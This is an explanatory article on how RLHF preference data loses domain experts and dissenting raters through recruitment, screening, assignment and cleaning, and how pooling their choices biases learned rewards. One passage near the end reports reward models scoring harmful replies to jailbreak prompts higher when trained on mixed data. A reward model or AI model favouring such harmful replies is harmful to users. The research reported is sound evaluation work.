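# How missing dissenters and domain experts in preference data bias what AI models learn as correct

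## What are raters' preferences supposed to tell a model?

Preference data is a record of human choices between answers written by a language model. A person, here called a rater (papers also use "annotator" or "labeler"), reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train the model to write more answers like the ones raters chose. The judgment of these raters, together called the rater pool, shapes what the model learns to treat as a good answer.

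Domain experts and dissenting raters are often missing from the pool of raters, or are outvoted within it. Domain experts have professional or advanced training in the subject of a question and can catch errors that lay raters, who lack that training, would miss. Dissenting raters judge an item differently from the majority, sometimes because the answer affects them differently. How much their absence matters depends on what a rater's choice was meant to convey, which developers rarely spell out.

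### From one choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. It becomes fluent, but it also reproduces whatever was in the text, including abuse and falsehoods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to steer the model afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and control theory.

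Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with tablets for high blood pressure. The model produces two answers. Answer A is a friendly yes, with the usual dose. Answer B warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A rater sees both and picks one, often on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that developers commonly reduce the scale to A or B before training. This discards how strongly the rater preferred one answer, and the reason for the choice was usually never recorded.

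When several raters judge the same pair, developers typically take a vote, and the winning choice becomes the majority label. Often, though, only one rater judges each pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, an early model trained on raters' preferences. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases. When it measured agreement, contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have made the opposite choice in roughly one comparison in four.

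Developers then train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above or below B's. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, a two-point lead gives 88%, and a one-point deficit gives 27%. The gap in scores can also be calculated from raters' preferences, as the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). If three quarters of raters prefer A, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

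Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices raters made as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. In a test that split the contractors into five groups and left one group out of training, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on only 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the scores captured more than a few individuals' quirks, although everyone in the test had come through the same hiring process.

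Only differences between scores count in the formula, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore means that raters would tend to choose that answer over its rivals, and it does not separately measure whether the answer is true. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. The probability P describes the raters who were in the pool, so removing a group can change P and, with it, the scores.

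In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to favour answers that score well. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model stood in for the contractors on questions they had never judged. A preference for the friendly yes about ibuprofen can therefore affect answers about other drugs.

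Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As Lambert sets out, under the drift penalty the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Solving for the score gives β·log(new probability / original probability), where β is the strength of the penalty, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the same prompt, so that term cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Developers can then put the language model's own probabilities into the same Bradley–Terry formula that a reward model uses, and train directly on the same raters' choices.

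Preference data can also come from programs and language models. In mathematics, a program can often check answers and automatically pair a right one with a wrong one. Elsewhere, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model comes with fully public human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, so outsiders can seldom tell who or what made each judgment.

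### Three roles for a rater

The ibuprofen comparison is recorded the same way whether the rater knew some pharmacology, followed the company's guidelines or liked the tone. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers need to decide which of these they are asking for, and distinguishes three roles for raters.

A rater may *extend* the designers' judgment. The designers know what they want but cannot review every answer, so they hire people to decide as they would. If a rater disagrees with them, they have no reason to defer to the rater. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues, who built it, wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They did so by writing the raters' instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room.

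A rater may instead give *evidence* about something the designers want to learn, so a surprising judgment is a reason for them to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as a safe dose, or what a community believes or values, such as which words it finds offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work in this category because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

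The remaining role is *authority*, in which a rater gives developers a reason to act because of who the rater is, much as a vote counts whether or not the voter is well informed. No single crowdworker has this authority. Coyne suggests that a group of raters can acquire it, and work as a kind of miniature legislature, if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

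A developer sets up the work differently for each role. The table follows Coyne and lists evidence about facts separately from evidence about a community's views because the two need nearly opposite methods.

| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the work | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement among raters | Majority label |
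| Evidence about a fact | People with knowledge of the subject | Agreement among raters | Majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither of these checks fits | Keep the share of raters on each side |
| Authority as members of the public | A random, representative sample | Neither of these checks fits | A question of fairness, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

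Developers most easily go wrong when they check raters' judgments. Inter-rater agreement measures how much raters agree beyond chance, which is a sensible test when there is one right answer for everybody. But if the aim is to find out how a divided public feels, low agreement may be the finding, and a developer who drops raters until agreement rises has discarded it.

The case for majority labels on factual questions rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is independently right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and adding raters raises that further. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right about 35% of the time, and adding raters lowers it further. So the column on hiring has to come first. On the ibuprofen question, a large panel of people who all find the friendly yes more convincing will produce a wrong label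 that looks very certain.

Majority rule has a different justification where raters hold authority. People who lose one vote can accept the result partly because they may win the next. A small group that is always on the same side never gets that chance, and Coyne allows that some groups' ratings may need extra weight in both the authority and evidence roles. In the extension role, raters are there to mimic the designers, so Coyne considers complaints that they do not resemble the public misplaced. Whether a missing dissenter is a flaw in the data thus depends on the role the developer had in mind.

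### Three things "correct" can mean

The roles help separate three meanings that a single click on "better" combines. An answer can be factually true, sound by the standards of a profession, and acceptable to the people it affects.

The ibuprofen question is about fact. If no rater knows that the drug can interfere with blood-pressure treatment, answer A may win every vote. The pool needs a pharmacist, and recruiting raters from more countries or age groups will not help unless some of them happen to know about the interaction.

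Professional soundness is harder for outsiders to judge. Suppose a parent asks how to bring down a baby's fever and gets an accurate paragraph about fluids and light clothing. A children's nurse would still fault it for not asking the baby's age, because a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical assessment. Lay raters would struggle to notice that omission. Coyne has no separate heading for professional standards, which seem to fall between the two kinds of evidence because they rest partly on facts about sick infants and partly on what practitioners have agreed to require. The community to sample is then the profession, and one member may not represent it. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) point to clinical data on which domain experts disagree in informative ways.

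For acceptability, suppose five raters compare two responses to a request for a comic sketch about an immigrant shopkeeper. Four prefer the version that gets its humor from his accent. The fifth, who grew up in a shop like his, prefers the other. No credential would have helped the four judge better, and the fifth's preference is not a fact they could have looked up. That perspective is lost when the pool has only one such rater, or none, and when a vote records four to one as a plain win. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers might want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

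So a missing expert most affects the first two kinds of correctness, and a missing dissenter most affects acceptability, but a dissenter can also be an expert. Fazelpour and Fleisher object to the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. They argue that people in a marginalized group often know things about their own situation that outsiders do not. Their examples include models that wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic and failed to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech. A rater who knows the dialect and votes "not toxic" against the majority is a dissenter who is also right about what the words mean. Simple quotas may not capture this knowledge, because Fazelpour and Fleisher caution that group membership does not automatically bring it. People gain it by reflecting together on the group's circumstances, and outsiders can gain it too.

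An expert can also be a dissenter. If a pharmacist picks answer B and four lay raters pick answer A, the majority label omits her judgment, just as it omits the shopkeeper's son's.

Some prompts raise questions of both fact and acceptability. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne would give the decision about answering to raters with public authority, because a refusal bears on democratic legitimacy. This is the most debatable of Coyne's assignments. Readers who think a model should state settled facts regardless of what the public prefers will want raters in the evidence role instead. The two roles could produce different training data from the same prompt.

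### What happens when the roles mix

Coyne considers some combinations harmless. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because juries tend to reach the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random. Extension and authority can't be combined, because raters chosen and corrected for agreement with the designers are no longer independent enough to speak for the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they have different aims. They are compatible if the designer simply wants the model to track the facts or the community's view, in which case the developer should hire raters suited to that goal.

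Coyne describes three ways an unplanned mixture goes wrong. *Self-defeat* occurs when one part of the process undoes another, for instance when a developer recruits raters to reflect community standards and then removes those who disagree with the designers. *Fragmentation* occurs when vague instructions leave each rater to guess at the role. InstructGPT's contractors had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and could reasonably have wondered whether that meant company policy, their own view or the public's. Coyne finds *misattribution* most troubling. It occurs when a developer presents the ratings as the verdict of experts or the public while keeping control of the result, and so appears to hand over responsibility it has kept.

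These are conceptual arguments, and Coyne has not measured how often each failure occurs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give some support to the worry about fragmentation. They draw on survey research to argue that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Raters who seem to disagree about values may therefore be answering different questions. They also warn that some ratings express no preference, because people asked for an opinion tend to give one even when they have none. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A lone vote against the majority may therefore come from an expert, from someone the answer would hurt, or from someone answering carelessly, and the record of choices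 looks the same in each case.

Coyne proposes that developers split "better" into separate qualities and run a separate process for each, instead of asking for one overall judgment. Knowledgeable raters would judge dosage, a representative sample would judge offensiveness, and the designers would follow their own taste on tone. This costs more, and it leaves open how much each quality should count when the scores conflict, as when some readers find the accurate answer insulting. Any single reward already contains such a weighting, usually unstated. Coyne suggests treating the weighting as another judgment and asking whether it, too, belongs to the designers, to knowledgeable raters, or to the public.

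## Where do dissenters and experts drop out of the data?

A developer can weigh a pharmacist's judgment against that of a shopkeeper's son only if both judgments reach the dataset. Developers can lose judgments when they recruit and screen raters, assign questions, choose which answers to show, set time limits and clean the results. Each step starts with what the earlier ones left, so even careful cleaning cannot restore a judgment that no rater gave.

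### Recruitment

A few developers have described their raters in enough detail to compare. Ouyang and colleagues described the raters for InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes those for an early Anthropic assistant, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes those for an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset and is the source for this table's count of Anthropic's raters.

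| Project | Raters | Where they came from | Language of the data | Raters per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | At least 96% English | Usually 1 |
| Anthropic's assistant | 115 | US crowdworkers, plus freelancers | English | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | US | English | 3 to 5, with 3 kept |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 66% not English | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |

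A pool's size can overstate how many people shaped the data. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of theirs. InstructGPT's pool was international, but three quarters of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, or about four people each.

Bai and colleagues tried raters from outside the US and thought their work was considerably worse. They based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study, so they used an informal impression to decide which countries' raters would shape the model.

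The choice of raters also affects which questions enter the data. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had hired Americans who were fluent in English and had no expertise in programming, so they removed all non-English prompts and tried to filter out any that contained code. This kept many uninformed ratings out of the dataset, but a reward model trained on it would see almost no human judgments about code. InstructGPT's prompts were slanted differently, because most came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company picked these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which tilted the group toward the employees' networks.

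### Screening

Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates in four ways. They compared each candidate's flags for sensitive text and rankings of answers with their own, looking for about 75% agreement on both. They also graded the candidate's replies to delicate prompts. Finally, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge, because the law did not let them hire by demographics. Although that question could bring in a wider range of people, the agreement tests could screen out those who disagreed with the researchers.

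Suppose an attentive candidate normally matches the researchers on 80% of items. Another candidate is just as attentive, but because of where she grew up, she sees a fifth of the items differently and matches the researchers on only 20% of those. She matches them on 80% of the rest, so her overall agreement is 68%, below the cutoff. A careless candidate who matches on 68% of every type of item gets the same score, so the test does not distinguish between them. An expert who knows more than the researchers about some items loses marks in the same way. Coyne would accept this kind of screening where raters extend the designers' judgment, but it does not suit a pool meant to represent the public.

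It is unclear how much the screening narrowed InstructGPT's pool. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If the test had mainly selected like-minded people, we would expect the screened group to agree more often.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They spot-checked raters' writing and kept a list of favored workers, but did not filter anyone for disagreeing. Dissenters could pass this screening, but so could people who were simply wrong. The team later found that these workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time on average, which it called poor. It did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred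 answers with web links that did not work.

Both projects date from 2022, and large developers have often published less since. As Wang and colleagues noted, Meta disclosed little about Llama 2's preference data beyond its size, over a million comparisons. For Llama 3, it gave a combined total of 10 million examples for preference data and other training data. The number of raters can also be uncertain. Google does not publish how many contractors work on its AI. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate of up to 12,000 across seven to ten firms, from someone who had been working with the raters at one of those firms.

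Makers of open datasets disclose more. For Community Alignment, Meta trained all raters, tested whether they were paying attention, and had people audit the raters' written explanations. These checks can catch carelessness without penalizing unusual opinions.

### Assignment

Including experts in a rater pool helps only if they get the questions that need their expertise. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip comparisons that needed expertise they lacked, although some raters used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they did not speak. Raters working on Google's AI model Gemini were likewise told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics.

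In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported from internal guidance that Google had reversed the rule. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed the report and quoted the new instruction to raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass the item to someone better suited to rate it. Android Authority also considered the old rule reasonable because it limited how far non-experts could steer answers in the wrong direction.

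Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, which need no specialist knowledge. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help the company measure how well its systems work. If so, the new rule did not put uninformed choices directly into Gemini's training. It could still have affected Gemini indirectly, because a company that measures quality badly may keep the wrong version of a model.

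The rule's effect depends on how Google used the notes in which raters said they were unqualified. If it set aside those raters' factual ratings, the rule did little harm and collected extra feedback on style. If it averaged them with everyone else's, a guess about chemistry counted as much as a chemist's judgment. Google did not make clear in its reply to Engadget which it did.

Contractors had faced similar problems with Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes guidelines that let them grade some answers using what they already knew or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. One training example asked them to judge Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. A quick search may well turn up the usual dose, but it is less likely to turn up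 an interaction with ibuprofen if the rater does not know to look for one.

### Working conditions

Raters also need enough time to use what they know. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet branch and the nonprofit TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 long interviews. Many of these workers get an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who do felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid for time spent waiting for work.

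The union also lists unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' complaints. Unclear metrics could discourage dissent even if nobody intends them to. A rater who does not know how the company scores her work, but suspects it compares her with other raters, has a reason to choose the answer she expects them to choose. A short time limit can have the same effect, because checking an unfamiliar claim takes longer than rewarding a confident tone.

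The survey is better evidence about the workers' circumstances than about the data. The union campaigns for these workers, the sample is small, and "data work" covers jobs other than comparing answers, such as rating search results. The survey did not measure whether hurried raters made more mistakes. Conditions also vary by project. The 19 InstructGPT contractors who filled in a satisfaction survey mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair.

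### Cleaning

After collecting judgments, developers remove those that look unreliable. HelpSteer2 is the best-documented case. Three raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. If their scores differed by more than two points, Wang and colleagues added two raters and kept only the three scores in closest agreement. Their vendor, Scale AI, removed the work of raters whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped any prompt where the remaining helpfulness scores for an answer still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, filtering removed about half of all annotations.

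Suppose the first three raters give an answer 4, 4 and 1. The gap is too wide, so two more raters join and give it 3 and 0. The three closest scores, 4, 4 and 3, average about 3.7, while all five average 2.4. The final record includes only the three raters who nearly agree that the answer is good and omits the two who thought it poor. If the 1 and the 0 came from pharmacists, the cleaning has removed the two best-informed scores.

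When a vendor removes raters who often disagree with others, it also loses everything else they rated. A careless rater may disagree at random, while someone with different values or better knowledge will disagree repeatedly on the same kind of question, but both can end up with low agreement scores.

Wang and colleagues were strict because noisy ratings can degrade a reward model and early agreement between raters was low. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was initially 0.465 for helpfulness. Clearer guidelines and the vendor's checks raised it to 0.706, and the final filter raised it to 0.791. The researchers also acknowledged that some differences between raters reflect personal preference, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise.

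HelpSteer2 produced good results on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must score a preselected better answer above a worse one. A version of Llama 3 trained on HelpSteer2 got 88.8% right, against 73.9% for the same model trained on Anthropic's 2022 data. Cleaning was only one of several differences between the two datasets, so the whole gap can't be attributed to it. Every RewardBench item has one fixed winner, so a high score doesn't show whether the reward model has lost the views of people who would have picked the other answer.

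In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later released the individual ratings with help from the dataset's creators, including samples that the original release had left out. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of the pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which raters had only slight preferences. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to taste or different readings of the prompt, rather than to mistakes.

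Before that release, they noted, public preference datasets had either one rater per item or a single label merged from several raters. With one rater, a dissenter can't be outvoted, but nobody can tell whether the recorded choice was typical. Anthropic's 2022 data has this problem. Bai and colleagues also left out every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest available preference, so the data excludes judgments from raters who were nearly undecided.

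Some filtering is still worthwhile, because some ratings are careless. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters, which would in principle spare someone who consistently disagrees with the majority. But the inconsistent ratings leaned in a particular direction, and removing the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who uses such a filter should check which views it removes along with the raters.

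### The answers on offer

A rater can only choose among the answers on the screen. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Zhang, Milli and colleagues point out that some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, the data won't show what religious raters wanted, however many comparisons they make.

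To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. For the analysis, they used two scales from cross-national research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing physical and economic security to emphasizing self-expression.

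People's choices varied widely on both scales in every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were secular and self-expressive. The models' range covered only 41% of the participants' scores. This figure depends on GPT-4o's classifications of the models' replies, which were correct for 80–91% of replies with known labels. The slant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and security-minded replies in Hindi.

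Developers usually generate the options for a comparison by sampling a model several times, with some randomness. When the researchers drew four replies this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional reply, and 30% contained at least one that emphasized security. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, since it can change a reply's wording without changing the values behind it.

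The next experiment separated the effect of the replies from the effect of the raters. It used prompts from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 raters and replies from 21 models. The researchers replaced the human votes with an LLM judge that always picked the reply closer to one chosen value, such as traditionalism, to imitate a pool of raters who all hold that value. They then trained two Llama models on these choices by several methods, including DPO. The trained models beat the original versions only about half the time, so they had barely moved toward the value. The replies hardly expressed the value, so even a unanimous pool of raters could not teach it.

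The researchers largely fixed this by asking one model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded reply rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on these sets beat their untrained versions about 70–90% of the time. The same LLM judge picked the winning replies for training and graded the trained models, so the experiment shows that models can learn the judge's version of a value, which may differ from how people who hold that value understand it.

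Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by human raters. For the first message of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary reply from Llama. They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which can help a reader tell a considered objection from a mistake. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each of the five countries. Unlike the survey, the subset does not match education and region. All the raters came through a data-labeling platform.

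Experts, too, can only choose between the answers they are shown. If both answers about ibuprofen leave out the warning, a pharmacist has to pick a bad one, and the data records it as the better answer. Asking for diverse values may not produce the missing fact, so someone who knows it may have to write the answer.

### The move toward paid professionals

In 2025 and 2026, developers have been paying for more specialized judgment. HelpSteer2 excluded code and languages other than English because its raters could not judge them. Its follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. It has 40,476 samples. Specialists rated the 12.2% on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the 21.9% on code and the 19.9% in languages other than English. The remaining 46% are general questions.

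The work has spread beyond technical fields. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* features reporters who do it, including one who has worked for Meta. Pay can be far higher than the union found. For Community Alignment, Meta paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and level of education. The leading companies publish so little about their raters that it is harder to establish what share of their preference data comes from professionals.

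These hires mainly fill the gap in factual and professional knowledge. A programmer can notice that code will fail, and a fluent speaker can notice that a sentence is wrong. Hiring by language also brings in people from more countries, but people chosen for fluency are not a representative sample of opinion in those countries. The firms that supply raters can also affect the ratings. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from the translation company Translated gave cautious verdicts more often than raters from Scale AI, and the researchers suspected that the two vendors had trained people differently. An apparent cultural difference in such data may therefore come from the vendors' instructions.

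The gap in values remains, and hiring professionals could widen it. People with advanced degrees are unlikely to represent the public, and no credential identifies the shopkeeper's son as someone to ask about jokes that mock his father. A developer who replaces a mixed group of crowdworkers with highly educated specialists may get better answers about medicine but a narrower range of views about humor, religion or family.

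Even after a developer hires an expert, later steps can discard her judgment. If four lay raters all like the friendly "yes" to the ibuprofen question, a developer who keeps only the three closest scores removes the pharmacist's warning, just as a majority vote would.

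## How does a missing group change the learned reward?

A pharmacist's judgment can remain in the data after recruitment, screening and cleaning and still not change what the model learns. Training a reward model merges everyone's choices into one score per answer, so that score depends on how much of the data each group supplied.

### The score gap on one pair

In the earlier question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, answer A is a fluent, friendly "yes" that is wrong, and answer B is the warning. In a hypothetical case, lay raters choose A 60% of the time and experts choose it 5% of the time, because even experts make mistakes.

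Let s_g be the share of judgments that come from group g, and p_g the probability that a member of that group picks A. The proportion of choices for A in the pooled data is then

P = Σ s_g p_g

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive what a reward model learns from this mixture. If the model predicts A with probability q, its average penalty in training is −P ln q − (1 − P) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals P. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled proportion:

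r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

With lay raters alone, P is 0.6 and the gap is +0.41 in favor of the wrong answer. If experts supply 10% of the judgments, P falls to 0.545 and the gap to +0.18. If experts supply half, P is 0.325 and the gap is −0.73, so the warning scores higher.

By the same formula, dropping a group with share s moves P by s times the difference between the other raters' probability and the group's own. For experts with a 10% share, that is 0.1 × 0.55, or 5.5 percentage points. Dropping a group that would have judged like everyone else doesn't change P, however large the group is. An unbalanced rater pool is therefore a warning sign, but it biases the reward only where the missing people would have chosen differently.

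The pooled figure also doesn't show who disagreed. A pool in which every rater picks A 54.5% of the time gives the same result as one with 90% lay raters and 10% experts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general proof that the mix of rater types cannot be determined from choices between two answers. To determine it, developers would need rankings of three or more answers.

### More raters from the same pool

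Collecting more data reduces sampling error, the random variation that comes from asking a limited number of people. For n independent judgments of one pair, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)). With 100 lay judgments, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 0.0 to 0.8. With 10,000, it would run from 0.37 to 0.45. If the developer wanted the value from a half-expert pool, −0.73, the extra 9,900 judgments would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

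*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this distinction to raters whose judgment may shift after long exposure to distressing material. Independent errors in random directions tend to cancel as the data grows, but a shift in one direction does not. Raters who share working conditions may also make the same errors, which makes the estimate less certain without changing the value it tends toward. In one illustrative calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, supply only as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured either effect in real preference data.

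*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* describes a controlled experiment without noise. Majority groups still dominated the learned reward, so averaging alone was enough to cause this.

Developers also cannot detect a bias that all their raters share by studying those raters' choices. If all the raters overrate fluent answers, the data looks the same as it would if fluent answers were better. *BA-DPO* (2026) formalizes this point. A developer can treat a shared preference as bias or as part of the reward without changing how well the model fits any single judgment. To decide between the two, the developer needs evidence from outside the pool, such as a pharmacist's answer or a check against a drug reference.

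### Why experts need more than their share

In the example, the two answers tie when experts have 18.2% of the weight. In general, they tie when the experts' share of the weight is (p_lay − 0.5)/(p_lay − p_expert). If lay raters found the friendly yes more persuasive and chose it 80% of the time, experts would need 40% of the weight to produce a tie.

Suppose that experts make up 10% of the population and a developer recruits them at exactly that rate. The pool is representative, but raters still prefer the wrong answer overall. Even if the experts never chose the wrong answer, P would fall only from 0.545 to 0.54, because experts make too few of the judgments to outweigh the lay raters.

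The developer could count each expert judgment more than once. With experts at 10% of raters, counting their judgments twice produces the tie, and counting them nine times gives them half the total weight. A majority vote has the opposite effect. If the developer draws panels of five at random from the same pool and keeps only each panel's majority label, A wins 58.4% of the panels, and the gap grows from +0.18 to +0.34 before training.

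The comic sketch about the shopkeeper calls for different weights from the drug interaction example, even with identical numbers. Suppose 10% of the public shares the son's background and picks the accent joke 5% of the time, while everyone else picks it 60% of the time. Leaving that group out of the pool gives a gap of +0.41, which misstates what the public prefers. Including the group at its true share gives +0.18, an accurate measure of the public's divided preferences. The pharmacist's competence is a reason to give her more weight on drug interactions, but not on comedy. A developer might still decide to give more weight to people who are the butt of a joke, but would need to defend that separately as a judgment about fairness.

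### How pooling loses strength of feeling

One such defense is that the joke matters more to them, which pairwise choices record poorly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For poorer students, that information may determine whether they can afford to go.

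Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose one point of benefit each by reading about the grant, while the other 20%, who are poorer students, gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 3.2 points. But four users in five choose the answer without it, so that answer's learned reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the poorer students gained only two points each, mentioning the grant would lower the average benefit by 0.4 points, yet everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which answer has the higher average benefit.

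The reward model instead learns to rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. With only two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but adding a third can change which of the two scores higher. Suppose that 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. Answer B always beats C and beats A 40% of the time, for an average of 0.7. The reward model scores B highest although most raters prefer A to B.

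A developer who adds a weak answer to the comparisons can change which of the stronger answers wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failings of Borda voting. It also notes that the analogy with elections is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless answers and keeps changing as developers collect data.

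Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context in real data, using Anthropic's early comparisons. Raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both sets has no information about which criterion the rater used. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful replies. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time. One trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time, because the helpfulness judgments counteracted the harmlessness judgments, all of which were still in the dataset.

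Losing information about how strongly people feel can also protect them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous, because a small group with extreme preferences could then dominate.

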